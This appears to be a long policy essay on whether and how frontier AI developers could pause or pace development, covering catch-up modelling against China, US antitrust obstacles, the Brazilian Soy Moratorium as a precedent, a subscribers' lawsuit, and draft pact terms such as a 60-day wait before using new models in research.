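Gan's main scenario also has a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve to catch up. He took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that they require copying to supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. So American developers have twice as much time as their lead suggests only if their rivals depend on copying that heavily, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Without copying, Gan's follower catches up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also has as much compute as the leader.

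A leader that slows down without stopping could stay ahead much longer. In the example above, it would never lose its lead if it took one step a month, because the follower can take only one step a month by itself. In Gan's scenario, the leader can stay ahead while spending less than 1 percent of its compute on research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead becomes very small, and the follower is still racing. The chance of a catastrophe falls only from 80 to 72 percent.

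Stopping completely for twelve months and doing safety research in the meantime works much better in the model. It cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 29 percent even if the follower never pauses, and to 27 percent if both do. Whether the follower pauses hardly matters because Gan assumes that the first country to build AI better than top human experts in every field can also end the danger from the other country's AI. Hirshleifer also named this kind of good, calling it "best-shot", as when several batteries fire at a missile and only one has to hit it.

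Without that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe in the model instead of 7 percent, because the follower goes on to finish its own dangerous system. All these percentages start from an assumed 75 percent risk for a leader at full speed, so they are useful only for comparing policies. They suggest that the harm a holdout could do depends heavily on whether careful developers could protect everyone from a careless one.

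### Why time to catch a cheat runs short

Gan mainly asks how long two rival governments could keep an agreement to pause if either might secretly break it. In his scenario, both countries' compute doubles every six months even while they comply. The later the country that is behind starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The other country has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

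Gan calculates that the agreement would be worth keeping for 18.9 months. He gets there roughly like this:

1. He gives each outcome a value to a country: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race.
2. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
3. A country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to do it.
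4. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth starting. The 18.9-month figure also depends on the leader being able to restart instantly. It falls to 10.9 months if restarting takes two months, or if compute doubles every three months. If both countries did the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months.

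The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the date. In this model, the longer a pause lasts, the faster its members have to catch cheating, unless they also limit new chips. Gan finds that two rivals with similar abilities and compute have less time to catch it than a clear leader and follower. He wrote about countries, but the same reasoning suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic, as close competitors, would have to monitor each other more closely than the United States would have to monitor China.

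### How much could democracies slow down?

Dario Amodei accepts that trailing competitors limit what his own proposal could achieve. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over projects in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. If U.S. companies slowed by more than that lead, he expected Chinese projects to pull ahead. He feared that these projects would skip the safety work and that, even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

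But Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of about seven months is too short for that, so the lead would have to grow or China would have to slow down too.

Anthropic, which has argued for a longer lead, wrote in a policy paper that democracies were well ahead in compute but that Chinese developers were "not far behind" in model capability. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company thinks the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models. A lead that long would leave room for a useful pause, but pursuing it could make Chinese cooperation less likely. ABC News reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety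 would look like while the United States was restricting China's compute.

David Sacks thinks slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. When Anthropic called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause, he accused it of using talk of risk to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). He could be right about the motive, since Anthropic would gain from weaker competition, but that has little bearing on how long a pause the American lead would allow. His point about adversaries is a strong objection to a year-long pause but a much weaker one to a six-week pause.

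Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions what a "lead" is. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that a better model isn't enough to produce drones, which also require factories, minerals and engineers. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through hacking. If he is right, falling slightly behind on benchmarks for a few months might do the United States little harm. He also warns that a very large American lead could convince China that it was running out of time to act and provoke an attack, which is a reason to be careful with the plan to widen the lead.

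### What if the followers depend on the leaders?

If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. The essay *America First* suggests that American developers might then be able to slow the frontier and keep their lead by coordinating only among themselves, particularly if they restricted releases more than internal development. It presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release builds on the public abilities of American models.

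There is some evidence of copying. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT, which means training other models on their answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, ABC News reported. Neither statement shows how far behind Chinese developers would be without distillation. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying gives the leader about three more months.

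Holding back releases would not be a pause, though. If American developers kept training in secret, they would keep their lead, but the danger from their unreleased models, which caused the break-ins of 2026, would remain.

### Would China agree to limits?

China's first response to Amodei's essay was to reject it. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook and pointed to its proposals for containing China.

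Chinese officials also worry about AI, however. That same weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the regime's security (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, takes Chen's essay as a sign that China has its own reasons to want limits. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks China's refusal reflects its rivalry with the United States and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

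The Fudan researchers are more doubtful. They argue that no state is inclined to limit its own abilities voluntarily and that a pause could never cover all the start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. The second objection is weaker for frontier training, which takes far more chips than most of those groups have.

The two governments did start talking. Before their September summit, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that an account linked to Chinese state television had warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Thorbecke recommended keeping the talks separate from the trade dispute. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two sides to begin discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed only to set up a channel for communicating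 about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements. Neither government announced a limit on training.

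In December Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. This makes an agreement somewhat easier to imagine, but a Western brand campaign could do little to bring one about. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes need a body with wider legitimacy, and proposes a United Nations process on verification.

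Even if China joined, some countries might stay outside. Finke considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries and suggests letting any member withdraw at four months' notice if an outsider gets enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Four months' notice might work against a country that still has to build one, but it could be too long if China were the outsider, because a Chinese developer with its chips already running might close more than half of a seven-month gap before the notice expired.

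## Would the law and the government allow it?

An American developer can legally pause by itself, but a joint pause would risk breaking US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. A good purpose is a weak defence. The risk would largely disappear if the government ordered the pause or Congress exempted it, but the Trump administration has so far dismissed the companies' requests for an exemption. Even a legal pact can collapse if a government makes it expensive to keep, as happened to the Soy Moratorium.

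### How the soy pact ended

Brazil's federal government backed the pact for years, but soy farmers' organisations fought it. Their main complaint was that the pact was stricter than the law (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). The farmers believed a few companies, mostly foreign, had taken away their legal right to clear part of their land.

Opponents attacked the soy pact partly through competition law. The traders were rivals who together bought most of the Amazon's soy, and they had agreed which farms not to buy from. An excluded farmer could reasonably call this a cartel. In August 2025 investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case and ordered the companies to suspend the pact. A judge blocked the order a week later, but the companies were still under investigation the following February (Chandrasekhar 2026,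 *Sustainable soy*).

The tax laws did more damage. Mato Grosso, Brazil's biggest soy-growing state, passed a law that denied any company in the pact tax breaks and access to public land, and other states passed similar laws. The Mato Grosso law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. On 25 December 2025, the traders' association, ABIOVE, gave notice that it was leaving the pact (Mongabay, *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat*, 2026). Its members include Cargill, Bunge and ADM, the three companies Greenpeace had singled out in 2006.

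Cheating had not destroyed the pact. Mongabay reported that only 3.4 percent of Amazon soy was breaking the rules when the traders gave notice.

On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional and that the states could still deny tax benefits to companies that kept to it. A Greenpeace lawyer, Angela Barbarulo, called this an apparent contradiction. A state can allow something without subsidising it, so the two findings are compatible, but together they gave the traders little reason to return. ABIOVE welcomed the end of years of legal uncertainty and spoke of the pact in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any similar agreement in the future.

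Mato Grosso undermined the soy pact without having to ban it. Any trader that stayed would have paid more tax than its rivals while refusing soy that they could now buy. In David Baron's terms, the state raised the cost of meeting the campaigners' demand above any damage the campaigners could threaten. A voluntary pact therefore needs governments at least not to interfere with it for as long as it lasts.

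AI developers could face the same complaint, because no American law limits how fast they may train better models, so any pause would be stricter than the law. The federal government could also discourage a pause by favouring developers that kept training, since it buys AI, licenses exports and controls land where companies might build data centres.

### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so a court first has to decide whether there was an agreement. Two petrol station owners may break the law if they agree to close at ten, but not if one just copies the other's hours. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself to support a claim of conspiracy.

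Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the two main tests that courts apply once they have found an agreement:

- **The per se rule.** Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The person suing doesn't have to prove that the agreement did any harm, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.
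- **The rule of reason.** For most other agreements, the court examines the facts and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

Courts are strict about agreements to limit output because these usually work like price-fixing. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake a fifth fewer loaves, the price of bread rises even if they never discuss it.

A pause in training differs somewhat, since developers could still sell as much access to their existing models as they liked. But it would delay new products, and antitrust law also protects competition to make products better. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

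The companies would presumably reply that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it feared that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. Without deciding whether the society was right about the danger, the court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress.

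This makes a pause awkward to defend even under the rule of reason, because its main benefit would be fewer deaths or disasters, not stronger competition. Developers might do better to argue that a joint pause would help the market, for example because businesses would buy more AI if they trusted it. That argument is plausible but much weaker than the real reason for pausing.

A friendly administration would not be enough to protect the companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal antitrust enforcement, but state attorneys general and private customers can also sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives, but it mostly does so for secret price-fixing and bid-rigging, so a publicly announced safety pact would be an unusual target.

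### Which kinds of pause would be legal?

In 2023 two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until someone had investigated and added safeguards. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of four versions of the scheme.

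| Version | How it works | Nearest example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | The training stops of 2026 | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop if any of their models fails | The Soy Moratorium | Considerable; a court could apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and stops if the auditor finds a danger at any of them | METR, if its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI required this | Uncertain; there is an argument for the rule of reason |
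| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders developers to stop | Export controls that held back finished models | None from obeying the order |

Using an auditor doesn't remove the difficulty, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor could help persuade a court to apply the softer rule of reason. He compares the arrangement to sport, where competitors must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. In 1984 the Supreme Court used that reasoning to apply the rule of reason to American college football's limits on televised games, but it still struck the limits down.

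The soy traders' joint promise, with one shared list of farms, worked better than the palm oil companies' separate promises, but separate promises would be legally much safer for AI developers. A campaigner could ask each developer to pause without creating an agreement between them. But if the campaigner passed assurances from one developer to another, a court might decide that the developers had reached an agreement through the campaigner.

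Michaël Trazzi's request, that a developer promise to stop if the others did, falls somewhere in between. One company's conditional promise is not an agreement, but if three rivals then published matching promises, a plaintiff could describe the first as an offer and the others as acceptances. OpenAI raised a similar question when it promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would probably have to agree to the assistance, and the deal might then count as an illegal limit on output.

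The campaigners themselves face less antitrust risk. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi because its organisers wanted political change. A consumer boycott for a pause would probably have similar protection. Cloud companies that jointly refused to serve a developer would face much more legal risk, since courts have sometimes treated boycotts by groups of competitors as illegal in themselves.

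Most other safety cooperation seems to carry fairly low legal risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow developers to test each other's models or tell each other about accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The legal problem is mostly with the promise to stop, which is what a pause campaign wants.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Dario Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They claim the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money.

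The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on things that executives said openly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes the plaintiffs' description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' approving posts as the acceptance, and then point to three further statements:

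1. In the essay, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a government waiver. The plaintiffs say this shows that he knew about the legal danger.
2. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs say this shows intent.
3. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

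Lehane's statement seems the most useful to the plaintiffs, because it goes beyond executives agreeing with each other in public. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. None of the September posts included a speed limit or a date. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything, since the companies have kept releasing better models. A signed pause with a start date would give a future plaintiff a much easier case.

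The plaintiffs object to the companies acting without regulation or an antitrust exemption, but not to their asking for either. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*.

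No ruling seems to have been reported yet. If the judge lets the case proceed, the companies may have to hand over internal messages about their talks, which could discourage further talks whoever wins.

As a rough example, suppose that a three-month joint pause cost 50 million American subscribers $2 a month each in lost value. The damages would be $300 million, or $900 million after tripling. The companies could afford that, and it is much less than the $8 billion in sales that a single large developer might lose during such a pause. An injunction, which the subscribers have requested, would matter more because it could forbid the companies to continue the agreement.

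### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, which a company can do without agreeing with its rivals to limit how fast they develop AI.

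By October the companies had gone further and approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned their sincerity in September because they were asking for both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

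Some critics of the industry share that suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they also suggest how the companies could hold safety talks in the meantime. Leading developers would gain from a pact that kept smaller rivals from catching up, but a pause that applied only to the leaders would give those rivals time to catch up. Lawmakers could therefore judge a proposed exemption partly by which companies the pact would restrain.

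Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. But *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that other senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. It apparently did not survive later negotiations.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which it asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should give special protection to AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for rules that suppressed competition. Another preferred regulation in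 advance, and thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

Several panellists thought courts could assess genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason. Felstead is more worried about pauses, because a court might not apply that test to them. The disagreement depends largely on what the pause is part of. A court might accept a short stop as a necessary part of a wider safety project, with shared tests and a clear end. It would be less likely to accept a bare promise by rivals to stop improving their products. One panellist also doubted that courts or agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, and cited the engineers' case.

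The government could reduce the uncertainty in several ways, but few of them would clearly cover a pause:

- Congress could extend a law that already protects joint research. Companies that register a research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act get the rule of reason and can limit any damages to actual losses. Felstead thinks the law's exclusions would probably leave out pauses, and suggests adding an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
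- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about hacking threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. It would protect exchanges of information and assistance, so it would clearly cover a warning about a dangerous model but might not cover an agreement to stop training one. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue for a bill to protect joint work on AI security.
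- The agencies could publish guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines mostly protected groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, so they would have done little for a pact of leading developers.
- The companies could describe a planned pact to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. Several panellists liked this option, known as a business review letter. It needs no new law, and a lawyer, Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests.

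Guidance and letters wouldn't stop subscribers or states from suing, and a new administration could reverse the government's position. A pact would also have to satisfy regulators outside the United States. Europe's top antitrust official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same report, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more before deciding whether safety collaborations were a problem, so as of September they had not ruled out allowing them.

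### How Washington has treated restraint

The US government has already punished one developer for holding back. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge under another law, declined to suspend the label while it considered the case.

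The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, so it doesn't show how the Pentagon would respond to a pause in training. But the government could make Anthropic's restraint expensive even though the company had acted alone and broken no antitrust law. A developer that paused while the Pentagon was waiting for a better model might reasonably fear the same treatment.

President Trump was hostile to pacing at first. On social media he rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". He asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that, if strongly enforced, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A week after Amodei's essay, he said he was setting up an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. By the end of September he was praising the White House Accord, in which the companies promised to police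 themselves without slowing down.

Yet the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks that summer and delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. It seems willing to hold models back when officials see a security threat and make the decision themselves. That willingness could help a campaign after a serious accident, because a government order would also solve the antitrust problem. It is much less likely to help a pact that companies negotiate among themselves while officials want them to stay ahead of China.

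American officials have also used antitrust law against voluntary pacts. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation but dropped it after about five months. In 2023, during the Biden administration, 23 state attorneys general wrote to members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a group of insurers that had pledged to cut emissions linked to their business, and warned that the pledge might break antitrust law. Many of the largest members left within weeks, although no court had ruled against them.

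## What kind of restraint could a campaign realistically win?

A campaign probably couldn't get the companies to stop training altogether. It has a better chance of winning a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one, because Anthropic already applies a short version to itself. Large customers might also agree to buy only from developers that let in outside evaluators. Either measure would slow AI development much less than a pause.

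| Demand | Who must agree | How a breach would show | Cost to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training more capable models | All the leading developers, or one that accepts falling behind | Evaluators find a large training run | Very high alone, lower together |
| Promise to stop if named rivals stop | One developer at a time | Rivals stop and the developer carries on | Nothing until rivals stop |
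| Stop when any developer's model fails a danger test | All the leading developers | Training continues after a failed test | Unpredictable |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | One developer or several | Company records of who used the model | Low now, higher as AI does more research |
| Buy only from developers with outside checks | Large customers | Purchase contracts and evaluators' reports | Low for developers that already have evaluators |

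### Stopping first, or promising to follow

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants developers to stop regardless of what their rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a milder version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). One developer would announce that it had stopped its large training runs and perhaps its smaller experiments. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to safety research and products. If no other company followed, it would resume training. This limits the loss from going first, though stopping alone for even a month or two could still lose the developer billions of dollars in sales.

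Irving doubts that a conditional promise, like the one Michaël Trazzi asked of Demis Hassabis, is always easier to win, although it looks easier because the developer doesn't have to act immediately. The developer has to promise to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and Irving thinks companies rarely act on evidence like that.

If Anthropic had promised to stop when OpenAI did, it could have argued either way about whether OpenAI's September stop, which had no announced end date, required it to stop too. A useful promise would name the rivals, define what they must stop and say who confirms it. It would also need a start date, because three companies that each promise to follow the other two could wait forever. But the more closely the promises match, the more they look like an agreement under antitrust law.

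### Coordinated pausing

Under Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme, if one developer's model failed a danger test, other developers would also stop work on similar models. As Felstead summarises it, the developers would publish no related research during the pause and would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

A pause could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor they all use, or a law. A campaign could most easily win one that relies on public pressure, but it would not oblige rivals to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic argued that month that it did not need to pause. A binding pause would have required other developers to stop work on similar models.

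Developers might resist the binding versions because a rival's failed test could halt their work at any time. That risk would also give them all a reason to want easy tests.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related idea, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before using it and stop development if it can't. Several of his objections also apply to coordinated pausing:

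- The stop may come too late. A company that has nearly built a dangerous model already has something worth stealing.
- Other people find it hard to believe a company that says it will stop once things become dangerous. Slowing down now is more convincing.
- Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to make contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve.
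- Companies would have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might behave badly.

The last objection is particularly awkward for a scheme that depends on testing. Developers would have to accept a fixed set of tests in advance, including ones they would rather not run.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, to keep people in control of the process. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

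Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier. According to Parekh, staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, and Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. Roughly,

delay to the next model = *w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

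where *w* is the wait in days and *k* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait delays its successor by about two days, and a 60-day wait by ten. If it doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 30 days. The limit therefore has more effect when self-improvement is faster, which is when its supporters most want it.

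The AI Futures Project used a much more detailed model to estimate the combined effect over several years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, which are very uncertain:

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
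| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next big training run pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. A campaign that judged concessions by how dramatic they sounded could easily choose the less useful one.

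Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, the 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, which he considers absurdly little.

A campaign could still build on Anthropic's concession by asking the company to lengthen its wait from 14 days to the 60 that Amodei recommends for everyone. It could also ask OpenAI and Google to match Anthropic, as Greenpeace challenged Cargill to match Wilmar. Investors don't seem to have minded the 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

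### A buyers' code

Under a buyers' code, banks, retailers and public bodies would refuse models from any developer that didn't let outside evaluators check its work. A campaign could ask each buyer separately, starting with the best known. Buyers would give up little, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have such evaluators and the other big American developers have promised outside audits.

For the same reason, the code would restrain developers very little at first. Its main value would be to give buyers a rule they could tighten later, for example by adding the waiting period. It could also set standards for evaluators. Karpf predicts that evaluators who sit beside far better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there. Buyers could insist that evaluators be free to publish without the developer's approval and be barred from joining the company for two years afterwards.

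### A draft pact

The waiting period and the buyers' code could support each other. A pact that combined them might look like this:

| Part | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Signatories | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each signs with the same evaluator, and the pact starts when all five have signed |
| Line | Research to make models more capable may use only models that finished training at least 60 days earlier. Safety and security work is exempt |
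| Cut-off date | 1 March 2027. Models that finished training before then are exempt |
| Monitor | Evaluators inside each company check records of who used each new model and for what. They publish only whether the company complied |
| Penalty | Customers that have signed the buyers' code stop buying from a developer that breaks the pact for a year |
| Term | One year, renewable |

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 April, and its researchers may not use it to improve future models until 31 May. If the evaluators find that a team used it on 20 April to design training tasks, they report a breach, and the customers leave.

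Whether the penalty would deter cheating depends on how much a developer gains by cheating. If new models make research 20 percent faster, a developer that cheats gets its next model ten days early. In the earlier illustration, a developer the size of Anthropic lost $27 billion by stopping alone for three months, so a ten-day advantage might be worth about $3 billion. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $17 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If the penalty were losing all five for a year, cheating would pay only if the chance of getting caught was below about 18 percent.

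If new models doubled the speed of research, a cheater would gain 30 days, worth about $9 billion. The chance of getting caught would then have to be at least 54 percent to deter cheating. The pact would become harder to enforce as it became more important. The largest customers may not sign either, since many of them probably compete on having the best model.

Evaluators would also have to decide which work counts as safety research. Better methods for training a model to follow instructions, for example, might make it both safer and more capable. And the pact would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

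The pact also needs a way to end. For treaties, Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. He warns that developers who expect a limit to expire may spend the time preparing to speed up again. A one-year pact would have this problem, but companies are much more likely to sign for a year than indefinitely.

### Should campaigners ask companies at all?

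Karpf thinks the industry should not police itself. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He compares Amodei's plan to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose business with Enron gave it a reason to overlook Enron's fraud. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

METR's November report is some evidence against this. METR's evaluators publicly said that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted much of the evaluators' evidence.

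Amodei also wants a law. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the rules he proposes for everyone. This could be useful practice, because a company that tries a 14-day wait will learn which research is hard to classify before legislators have to define it. He and Karpf disagree mainly about how much influence Anthropic should have over the law.

Others think only an international agreement would be enough. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the staff letter, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". Team Human, a public campaign launched in the autumn, also demands an international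 agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

Steven Adler's call for predictable, verifiable pacing is more modest. He also told Nolan that companies should use the extra time to add serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. The draft pact would provide the pacing but not the controls, because a developer could wait 60 days without making anything safer.

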